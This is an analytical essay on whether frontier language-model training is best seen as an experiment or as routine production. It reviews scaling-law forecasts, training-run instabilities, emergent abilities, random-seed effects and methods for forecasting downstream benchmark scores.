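A defender of the experiment framing can reply that a flagship run can be compared with the developer's forecast for it. König and colleagues themselves note that training a large model is a way to verify that a scaling law holds at that size. The run can't show the effect of each choice in the training recipe, but it can prove the forecast wrong. The test is fair only if the developer commits to a forecast before the run and leaves a record that others can check.

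Marin publicly registers a forecast before its big runs, then shows the training data live. One of its projects was Delphi, a family of models for studying scaling. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the registered forecast for the largest Delphi model came within 0.2 percent of its actual final loss, and the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run. The team also trained several of the larger Delphi models more than once with different random seeds, which helps show how large a forecast error chance alone could cause.

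The forecast for the 535-billion-parameter model was a weaker test. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public prediction, based on runs 300 times smaller, of the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark of how well models predict text from many sources. But Open Athena called the prediction a lower bound on performance, because the team meant to keep improving the model as it trained. The team updated the data mix and changed how the chips exchanged data before the run ended on 5 November 2026. If the model does better than the lower bound, we can't tell whether the scaling law was accurate or the improvements made up for its errors.

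The run otherwise went so smoothly that Hall (2026), a co-founder of Marin, found it almost boring. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall wrote that the team knew "almost exactly" what model it would get before the run started. By contrast, for an earlier run that trained a model with 32 billion parameters, the team chose its settings with little preparation and used borrowed chips that it could lose at any time. Marin's retrospective describes the approach as starting the run, measuring heavily and making changes midway based on evidence. The recipe had worked for a smaller model and mostly worked again, but the loss became unstable between about steps 70,000 and 80,000, and the team had to alter the architecture to continue.

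Marin's flagship runs went from improvised to nearly routine in little more than a year, mostly because the team prepared better. It's less clear that the largest companies can do the same, because Marin works some way behind the frontier. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts Marin's 67-billion-parameter model nine to fifteen months behind the best open models of similar size. Dial also kept the new model close to designs that had already worked, and a company building the most capable model in the world has fewer precedents to follow.

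Even with a well-registered forecast, a run is an experiment only about what was forecast, so a run with only a forecast of loss doesn't test the model's dangerous capabilities. Testing a forecast may also be a minor reason for doing the run. Dial lists demonstrating predictable training as one of Marin's goals, but ranks it second to producing the best possible model by December. A commercial developer would presumably be delighted if a model turned out far better than forecast, even though the forecast was wrong.

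### Updates to an existing model

Post-training updates are difficult to classify because they vary in size. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending, it assumed that turning GPT-4o and its smaller version into reasoning models took 1 to 30 percent of the compute used for the originals. For other updates to GPT-4o, it assumed 1 to 100 percent. A developer could easily repeat an update at the bottom of that range, but one at the top would be as hard to repeat as a flagship run.

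When an update takes little compute, the developer can make the comparison that a flagship run lacks. Because it still has the starting model, it can train two copies that differ in only one respect and test both, which gives both terms of König and colleagues' formula. If it trains only one copy, it can still test the model before and after the update, which shows what the whole update changed but not which part was responsible.

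These comparisons are informative about post-training but can mislead researchers about pretraining. For example, to study how much private text a model might leak, researchers often train a finished model on that text several times. In pretraining, a model is typically trained on a text only once and often forgets it if it came early. König and colleagues argue that such experiments therefore tend to overestimate the leakage.

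Whether an update is an inquiry also depends on how well the developer knows the method. When Marin began post-training its own models, the open software for reinforcement learning was immature and there was little good public data, so the team had to work out much of the process itself. Applying the same established process to each new version of a model is much closer to production, even if the company tests every version carefully.

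In the other sense of "experiment", exposure to unknown risk, the four kinds of run rank in almost the reverse order. The thousand small models that Held describes were good inquiries and could hardly have hurt anyone. A frontier flagship run is usually the poorest inquiry of the four, but it produces the model that people have the least experience with. Even a cheap update may add to the risk if it gives a model skills that the earlier version lacked. OpenAI ran automated tests for dangerous capabilities throughout GPT-4.5's training and on early post-trained checkpoints, although it already had a projection of how the model would perform.

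## Predictable loss and the case for routine production

The case for treating training as production starts with pretraining loss, which falls smoothly as compute increases. A developer can measure this trend in small runs and use it to roughly predict the loss of a flagship run. If the developer can also keep the run going through hardware faults and recover when the loss becomes unstable, the work has a lot in common with running a factory.

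### From small runs to a forecast

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The team, at DeepMind, wrote a model's final loss as

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The other five letters on the right are constants that the developer has to estimate.

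The formula comes from comparing three predictors. The first is an ideal one that assigns every possible next token its true probability. Even its loss is above zero, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose, and *E* is this minimum loss. The second is the best possible network with *N* parameters. A finite network can only approximate the ideal, and A/N^a is the loss this adds. The third is the network that training produces after a limited number of steps on *D* tokens, and B/D^b is its additional loss compared with the second. The trained network's loss is the sum of these three terms.

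Theory gives only rough guidance about the exponents. For simple two-layer networks, the first shortfall should shrink as 1/N^0.5, and training of this kind can't shrink the second any faster than 1/D^0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues measured smaller exponents, 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, then chose the constants that best fit the formula to the final losses. Their measure of error gave less weight to large misses, so that a few odd runs wouldn't distort the fit. Putting a larger model's *N* and *D* into the formula then gives a forecast of its loss.

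Developers usually know their compute budget, *C*, before they know how large a model to train. Each parameter needs about six operations per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment, so C ≈ 6ND. If we replace *D* with C/(6N) and look for the lowest loss, we find that it occurs where aA/N^a = bB/D^b. When the developer keeps to this balance as the budget grows, both shortfalls shrink at the same rate, and the formula reduces to

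L = E + R, where R is proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b))

*R* is the reducible loss, the part that more training can still remove.

Suppose that *E* is 1.7, that *R* is 1.0 after 10^20 operations, and that *R* falls as C^(−0.05). A run of 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times as much compute, so *R* is 10,000^(−0.05), or about 0.63, and the loss is about 2.33. If the true exponent is −0.048, *R* is about 0.64 and the loss is about 2.34. The model then typically gives the right token a probability of 9.6 percent instead of 9.7 percent. Small fitting errors therefore have little effect on large extrapolations of loss, because most of the loss is the constant *E* and the exponent is so small that even a huge increase in compute reduces *R* only modestly.

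Small forecast errors matter more to a developer choosing between two recipes. In this example, lowering the loss from 2.34 to 2.33 would take roughly 45 percent more compute. The forecast may be accurate enough to show whether a run is on track but too coarse to show which of two designs needs less compute.

### The record on pretraining

The most famous results predate 2025 and are old by this field's standards. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss follows power laws in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Within a wide range, details like the network's depth and width had little effect on loss. They recommended training very large models on fairly modest amounts of data.

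Hoffmann and colleagues agreed that loss was predictable but disagreed with Kaplan and colleagues about how to use more compute. For ten times as much compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplying both by about 3.2. They attributed the difference mainly to the learning rate, which developers normally lower during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models, so a loss measured partway through was higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended there. This made training on less data look worse than it was. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the scaling relationship bends slightly at larger sizes.

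Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two recommendations directly. With 10^21 operations, their 2.8-billion-parameter model reached a lower loss than a 4.7-billion-parameter model, the size Kaplan and colleagues would have chosen. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind had used for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks.

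One of Hoffmann and colleagues' three sets of estimates was wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a published graph and found that the estimates didn't fit them. The DeepMind team confirmed that its fitting program had averaged errors where it should have added them, which made the program stop too early. The corrected floor is 1.82 instead of 1.69, and the exponents are about 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data.

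For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.53 with either the unrounded original constants or the corrected ones. For Chinchilla, which used nearly 5,000 times as much compute, the original constants give 1.92 and the corrected ones give 1.97. The bug shifted the forecast by less than 3 percent, although that's about a third of the loss that further training could still have removed. It had a much larger effect on the design advice. The faulty constants imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio the team had used for Chinchilla based on its other methods.

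The disagreements of this period were therefore mostly about how to get the lowest loss for the money. A developer who followed the 2020 advice could still forecast its loss but paid more than necessary to reach it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed budget, and that because smaller models are cheaper to use, developers often train them on far more data.

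OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss was a more demanding test because it extrapolated over a factor of at least 10,000 in compute. The company fitted a power law plus a floor, as in the worked example, and measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The forecast used no partial results from the run.

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would write code, using models trained with at most one thousandth of the compute. It tested them on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, leaving out the 15 hardest and dividing the rest into six groups by difficulty. It fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate and registered its forecasts before training finished. The forecasts were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on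 the easiest group.

These results are impressive, but OpenAI chose what to publish. It showed the loss forecast as a point on a graph and withheld the model's size and training compute, so nobody outside the company could repeat the forecast. The coding method also needs every small model to solve each problem at least occasionally, because researchers can't extrapolate from a pass rate too low to measure.

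Other developers have had similar success. König and colleagues cite DeepSeek, which accurately predicted the performance of its 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with 1,000 times less compute. Marin publicly registered its forecast for its largest Delphi model, which arguably makes that forecast better evidence than either, even though the model was much smaller.

Scaling laws are now an ordinary design tool. Meta rebuilt its pretraining recipe over nine months, then judged the result by fitting a scaling law to a series of small models (*Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). It concluded that the new recipe could match its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. This is close to how a manufacturer tests a new process before installing it at full scale.

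A forecast can also serve as a quality check during the run. If the loss settles well above the predicted curve, the team has reason to look for a bug, even if every machine appears to be working. OpenAI compared its GPT-4 predictions with the final run partly to gain confidence in the training. A defender of the production framing can fairly compare this to a factory checking its products against a tolerance.

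### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Pretraining had well-tested scaling laws for years before reinforcement learning had anything comparable. The first large systematic study was by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip). They forecast the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that are correct. Since a pass rate can't rise above 1, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

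P = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

*P₀* is the starting pass rate, *P_max* is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute, and *s* sets how steeply it rises. *M* is the compute needed for half of the possible gain. If *s* is 2, for example, a run that uses three times *M* achieves 90 percent of the gain.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely matched the run's results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger model, they used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to forecast performance at 45,000. They repeated a shorter run three times and estimated that the fitted ceiling could be off by about 0.02 in either direction.

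The recipe had a large effect on the ceiling. Computing the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better with little compute looked worse once the researchers extrapolated their results, and some design choices made training unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours. The curve is therefore a good guide once a developer has found a stable recipe.

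This is a much weaker forecast than OpenAI's for GPT-4. It extrapolates a run to two or three times the compute already used, whereas OpenAI's extrapolated across a factor of 10,000. It also predicts the end of a run from its beginning, so the developer has already used a third to a half of the run's compute by the time it has the forecast. Shorter runs did help the researchers choose between designs, with a sixth of the compute of the largest run. But the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and the formula assumes that the starting model and the data stay fixed.

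In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) forecast performance on problems outside the training set. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but less reliable for coding and planning.

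They also compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one, in which the score rises by the same amount every time compute doubles. Over the first 200 steps, both curves fitted very well and were often nearly indistinguishable. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler curve, which has no ceiling, while the other model began to level off as the S-shaped curve predicts. Cheng and colleagues proved that, under simplified assumptions, both curves approximate the same learning process over a limited range. This explains why each can fit so well and why a good fit is poor evidence about what happens beyond that range.

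Meta reported that its new methods gave Muse Spark "smooth, predictable gains" from reinforcement learning, including on tasks the model had not trained on. In the same announcement, Meta acknowledged that large-scale reinforcement learning is notoriously prone to instability. A smooth curve drawn after the run is also weaker evidence of predictability than a forecast registered before it.

The case for calling training routine production is therefore weaker for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, and this difference matters more as companies spend more on reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues note that for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, DeepSeek used only 3.75 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, but that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

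### Keeping a large run on course

A forecast is of little use if the run keeps breaking down, which was a real possibility in 2022. That year, Meta trained OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3, on 992 chips over roughly two months. *OPT* (2022) reports that hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and swap out over 100 machines. The team estimated that the run also restarted automatically more than 70 times. When the loss diverged, the team found that it could recover by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint. It also tried several other experimental changes during the run.

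The loss spiked repeatedly while Google was training PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model. *COPUS* (2026) reports roughly 20 spikes, and says that each time the team went back about 100 steps and skipped the data that had set off the spike. Other large runs of the time were much more stable. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that one or two chips failed each week during the training of its 176-billion-parameter model, but that the loss spiked only once and the model quickly recovered.

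Automation has since taken over much of the repair work. *HLAT* (2024) describes training on Amazon's Trainium chips. In a trial run without automatic recovery, the system was working 77.83 percent of the time. In the main run, software replaced faulty machines and restarted training from the latest checkpoint, and the figure was 98.81 percent. The two runs may have differed in other ways, but most of the gain plausibly came from not having to wait for an engineer.

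The 2025 survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* calls the training of DeepSeek-V3 "remarkably stable". The model had 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, far more than any of the 2022 models above. This description is hard to compare with a count of restarts, but it fits the idea that large runs have become routine, as does Hall's account of Marin's latest run.

The K2 flagship run of 2026 fits the case for routine production less neatly. The team went back to an older checkpoint 40 times, 35 of them after a spike, and the longest rollback was 4,217 steps, a little under 1 percent of the run. Soon after the jump near step 199,555, the run had trouble again near step 200,520. *K2-Horizon* reports that the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times there and got past only after a rollback to step 200,000. Recent runs can evidently still be unstable, though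 the K2 Team's unusually complete records may make this one look worse than less documented runs.

Most loss spikes do little harm. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a paper on training the 300-billion-parameter Ling model, distinguishes two kinds. Narrow spikes last a few steps and barely affect the model, while wide ones can push benchmark scores down almost to chance. The Ling team found spikes difficult to eliminate completely. When the team's software detected one, it skipped that update to the model and put the data back at a random later point in training.

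Researchers don't know exactly why the loss spikes in large runs. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates one possible mechanism with a model that has only two parameters, *w₁* and *w₂*, and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The lowest losses lie along the floor of a curved valley, whose walls are steeper in some places than in others. If the learning rate is too high for the steepness, each adjustment overshoots the floor and lands further up the opposite wall. With a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps before the model reaches a gentler part of the valley and settles. It is not yet known whether the same thing happens in large pretraining runs.

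This may not count much against the production framing, since factories also have stoppages, and manufacturers can control some faults they don't fully understand. Checkpoints also let a developer undo the damage in a way that few manufacturers can. In the first phase of the K2 run, 69 percent of instability episodes occurred in stretches of training that the team later discarded, so they were not part of the final model's training. In the second phase, the share was 35 percent.

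How the developer responds to a fault can still affect the forecast. Restarting from a checkpoint and continuing as before doesn't change the recipe, but lowering the learning rate partway through, as the OPT team did, makes the run somewhat different from the one planned. Reliability here also means only that the run finishes with a normal loss, and the developer can't tell from that what the model has learned.

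### What a forecast takes for granted

Published scaling laws can make forecasting look easier than it is. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) concluded that researchers often fail to find reliable laws in small models because most of them don't tune the models thoroughly enough. They estimated laws from models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. For each size, they tried many combinations of settings such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to estimate one, and with 64 the law was clear but imprecise. They needed 256 to get an accurate law.

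Small models need so much tuning because few combinations of settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. But small models take very little compute to train. When data grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

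This supports the production framing, since it suggests that loss follows the same regular pattern even in tiny models. But Lourie and colleagues also found that small errors compound as the forecast extends further. They made several independent estimates of the same law, each from 128 runs. The estimates agreed well near the data but diverged farther out, mainly because their values for the floor differed widely.

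The forecast in the worked example, which spanned a factor of 10,000, barely moved because the example assumed that the developer knew the floor exactly and had only the exponent slightly wrong. In small runs, the developer can measure only the total loss, which was 2.7 at 10^20 operations, and has to infer how much of it is floor. If the floor is 1.5, then *R* starts at 1.2, and the same exponent gives a loss of 2.26 at 10^24 instead of 2.33. Larger trial runs narrow the range of plausible floors, which is one reason for developers to pay for them.

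Uncertainty about the floor can change which design looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for the network's normalization layers, which keep its internal numbers in a workable range. The design now in common use stayed ahead at every scale when they gave both designs the same floor, but when they estimated the floors separately, the other was projected to overtake it at sizes beyond those they had tested. The formula couldn't settle the choice, and they sensibly preferred the common design, partly because it was easier to tune and did better near the data.

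A scaling law also assumes that the flagship run follows the same recipe as the small runs, enlarged by fixed rules. The architecture and training method must stay the same, and the learning-rate schedule must suit the length of the run. Hoffmann and colleagues found that performance suffered noticeably when the schedule was more than 25 percent longer than the run. Small runs alone can't confirm that the law will still hold at the target size.

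Several developers and research groups, including DeepSeek, have reported that scaling laws for model and data size hold only while the composition of the pretraining data stays the same. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, DeepSeek also found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters was lower for higher-quality data. Some regularities do carry over between datasets, and Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the same best split of compute between model size and data for web text and computer code. But a developer that changes its data has to fit the constants again, and flagship runs often use new data as well as more compute.

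Changing the data also weakens the link between loss and capabilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have similar capabilities when they reach the same loss, even if nobody could have named those capabilities beforehand. With different data, equal loss no longer implies similar capabilities. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that even when overall loss falls smoothly, scores on individual tasks can rise, level off or get worse.

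## Emergent abilities and the limits of forecasting

A developer that has forecast its model's loss still has to work out what the model will be able to do. The argument for calling training an experiment is strongest here, because models may fail a task completely at several sizes in a row and then do it well at the next.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper concludes that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. On an arithmetic test that included three-digit addition and subtraction, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped well above chance at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 operations.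 LaMDA, a family of Google models, did not make the jump until 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 operations, so a forecast for one family based on the other would have been wrong.

A series of failures can be misleading. Another test, Word in Context, requires a model to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did much better without the changes they had proposed, apparently because it was bigger.

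Better data or training methods can lower the model size at which an ability appears. Wei and colleagues give the example of instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. In one study, it made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. Other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models with a different design.

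*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets credit only if every token is right. If it gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its score is about p^10. As *p* rises from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.98, the score rises from about 11 percent to 35 percent to 82 percent. Accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter, but the score becomes more than seven times as high. If *p* were 0.5, the score would be about 0.1 percent, which usually looks like zero on a test of a few hundred questions.

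Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of requiring a perfect one, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the strict score but added many more test questions, they found that even the small models were right more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. They also produced jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough score.

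Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even among models that scored near chance. But they couldn't use this to predict the model size at which the scores would start to rise sharply.

Schaeffer and colleagues drew their smooth curves through models that already existed, on tasks where people had already reported jumps, so the curves are not forecasts. To make a forecast, a developer has to choose the task and the measure beforehand, extrapolate the accuracy per token to a model size that nobody has trained, and convert it into the score that matters. The conversion can magnify small errors. If the developer forecasts an accuracy per token of 0.98 and is off by 0.01 in either direction, the score on ten-token answers will be 74 or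 90 percent, and the forecast is still useful. On hundred-token answers, the score will be 5 or 37 percent. The conversion also treats the tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue, and in a long chain of reasoning one early mistake can make everything after it wrong.

A smooth measure can also improve when the ability it is meant to track does not. Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks vanished when they used the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a model can improve its Brier score without getting better at telling right options from wrong ones. Suppose each question has four options and each option is correct equally often. A model that always puts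 all its probability on option A averages a Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives every option 25 percent scores 0.75, half as much, though it is no better at telling which option is correct.

Some jumps remain even under a smooth measure. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found them on two common benchmarks when they measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer. They also point out that the measure that matters most for policy may be all-or-nothing. This is plausible for dangerous abilities, since a program for breaking into a computer may be useless if even one step is wrong.

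However, an attacker who can check the result may be able to try again. A model that succeeds in 11 percent of attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 69 percent of the time. A strict score can therefore be reassuringly low even when the model is already dangerous in practice. Smooth measures are useful as a warning that the strict score may be about to rise, even if they can't show exactly when.

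### The role of chance

Researchers on both sides of this dispute usually looked at one training run per model size, which hides the effect of the random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on addition from hundreds of different seeds. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40, so the models had to learn a method that worked on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes, the distribution of scores across seeds had two peaks, because some models learned the method and scored well while others largely failed.

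As the models got bigger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped once successes outnumbered failures. If a researcher trains only one model at each size, the random seeds can determine whether the scores seem to improve steadily or jump. Zhao and colleagues found examples of both with identical data and settings. The results still formed two peaks when they replaced the exact-match score with a continuous one, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so strict scoring can't fully explain the jumps.

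The models did need a minimum size. No single-layer model learned to add the longer numbers, however wide it was. Highly successful runs suddenly appeared at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. On a second task, counting, the average score fell as models grew within some size ranges because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept getting better.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated this by taking Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, randomly resetting the last attention layer and the output layer, and training them further. They used 80 seeds for each mix of training data. When 10 percent of the data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the smaller models split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above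 the 25 percent expected from guessing. The larger models consistently scored around that level or above it. The models near zero had failed to answer in the multiple-choice format at all, so the split is weaker evidence about knowledge than it may seem.

In June 2026, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for the cause of emergent abilities inside the models in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a set of open language models with many saved checkpoints, using five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten seeds at each size. In one task, the model sees a sequence of numbers followed by most of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next number. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier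 on average. Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. Attention is divided among many units called heads. To continue a repeated sequence, some heads must attend to the previous token and others must find where the current token appeared before. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This gave the earlier checkpoint most of the new ability, so the lack of these patterns had evidently been the main limitation. In a separate experiment on an artificial task, models learned smoothly and almost instantly when the researchers steered their attention towards the right pattern from the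 start.

These models are tiny by current standards, and reliability rose with size in both studies. Chance may still matter in a flagship run, because a flagship model may be close to the threshold for much harder abilities, just as a model with 14 million parameters is close to the threshold for copying. A defender of the production framing could reasonably infer that chance hardly matters at that size, since a flagship model would learn every ability in these experiments whatever its seed. To find out, a developer would have to repeat a frontier run many times with different seeds.

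Suppose a training run has a 30 percent chance of producing a certain ability, and models with the ability score 90 percent on a test while models without it score zero. The average score over many runs would be 27 percent, but a developer who trains once gets either 90 percent or zero. A forecast of zero would be right seven times out of ten, which is a poor basis for safety planning. If three companies train comparable models, the chance that at least one of the models acquires the ability is about 66 percent.

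The developer also learns little about the odds from a single failure, because failure would be unsurprising whether the chance of success was 30 percent or 3 percent. It also can't assume that a second run with the same recipe would lack the ability. The best forecast here is the probability that the ability will appear. One run can't show whether that probability was right, but a long record of forecasts could show whether abilities given a 30 percent chance appear about 30 percent of the time.

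### How accurate forecasts of abilities are

Ordinary forecasts of test scores have a mixed record. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study relating scores to pretraining loss. Scores improved in the smooth way the usual formula predicts on only 18 tasks (39 percent). On the rest, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

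Apparently harmless choices could also change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from another study and found that three followed a different pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one study but followed a clean law in the other. The two studies had used different numbers of answer choices. The text used to measure loss mattered too. On one reading test, models trained on one dataset seemed to improve faster than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but slower when they measured it on computer code.

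The 39 percent figure comes from one set of models and measures how often a simple curve fits, not how far a forecast would miss. Lourie and colleagues also say their criticism applies to current practice. They think these forecasts could become routine as researchers understand them better, just as training neural networks did after once being notoriously hard.

Loss is a better guide to test performance when the pretraining data stay the same. In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues used over 6,000 checkpoints, including many from their own models of about 420 million parameters. They changed one aspect of training at a time and compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to nine common tests. Changing the architecture, model size or optimiser settings had little effect on the relationship between the two losses, but changing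 the pretraining data shifted it substantially.

The evidence for the rule that equal loss on the same data means similar capabilities comes from measuring how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, not whether it chose that answer. One model in that research never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, although its loss on the answers followed the predicted curve. Zhao and colleagues also dispute that loss makes abilities predictable, because they found that models trained on the same data could differ completely in one skill. Both findings can hold if loss determines how well a model does on average but some individual skills depend on chance.

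Forecasting is hardest when every small model scores near zero. Snell and colleagues dealt with this by fine-tuning small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model begins to succeed at a higher pretraining loss than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt. The more examples it trains on, the earlier this happens. For each amount of fine-tuning data, they described the score as

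score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

*L* is the pretraining loss, *E* is the loss at which the score begins to rise, *B* is the score before that point, and *A* determines how fast the score rises afterwards. They measured how *E* changed as they reduced the fine-tuning data, then extrapolated to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

Snell and colleagues tried this on four benchmarks where larger models had already shown a jump, using checkpoints of models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Their estimates of *E* were all within 0.1 of the true value, many were much closer, and each came with a range of probable values. In some cases they could forecast the jump from models trained with a quarter of the compute it required. An error of 0.1 can still mean a large difference in compute. In the earlier worked example, where 10^24 operations gave a loss of 2.33, lowering the loss by another 0.1 would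 take about 30 times as much compute.

In November 2026, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, reported a forecast over a much longer range. They made the tests easier by giving models part of a worked solution, or by combining a model's predictions with those of a stronger model that had the solution. Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored almost nothing without it. More help had much the same effect as more training compute, so the researchers could fit both with one S-shaped curve. In its simplest form, this is

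score = 1 / (1 + e^−(aC + bH + c))

where *C* is the logarithm of training compute, *H* is the amount of help, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants to estimate. Setting *H* to zero gives a forecast for the original test. Their full version also allows for a minimum score and a ceiling.

They fitted the curve to Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 operations and used it to forecast the score of the model trained with 10^23. That model got 25.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points. A standard curve fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, the standard method forecast nearly 100 percent for a model that got 12 percent, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

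Random seeds affected the forecast error here too. Nine versions of the Delphi forecast had a mean error of 3.3 points when van Adrichem and colleagues averaged three seeds at each compute level they fitted, and 10.2 points when they used only one seed per level.

A safety team would need to know more before relying on this method. The largest models already existed when the method was tested, and the main results leave out cases where every model in a family scored zero, since predicting another zero is trivial. The team wouldn't know beforehand whether it had such a case, so it would want to know how often the method forecasts a rise that doesn't happen. The method also requires a worked solution to every problem, and van Adrichem and colleagues expect such benchmarks to become harder to build as models improve.

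In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (May 2026), Patel, Reddy and colleagues measured how well models predict experts' worked solutions, for example whether the expert's next token was among a model's five most likely guesses. They calculated 80 such statistics and learned how to combine them to rank models. They tested this on 18 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and six difficult benchmarks. On benchmarks they had held back, their ranking had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on general web text. The models came from six families, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results suggest that loss is a poor guide for comparing models trained on different data.

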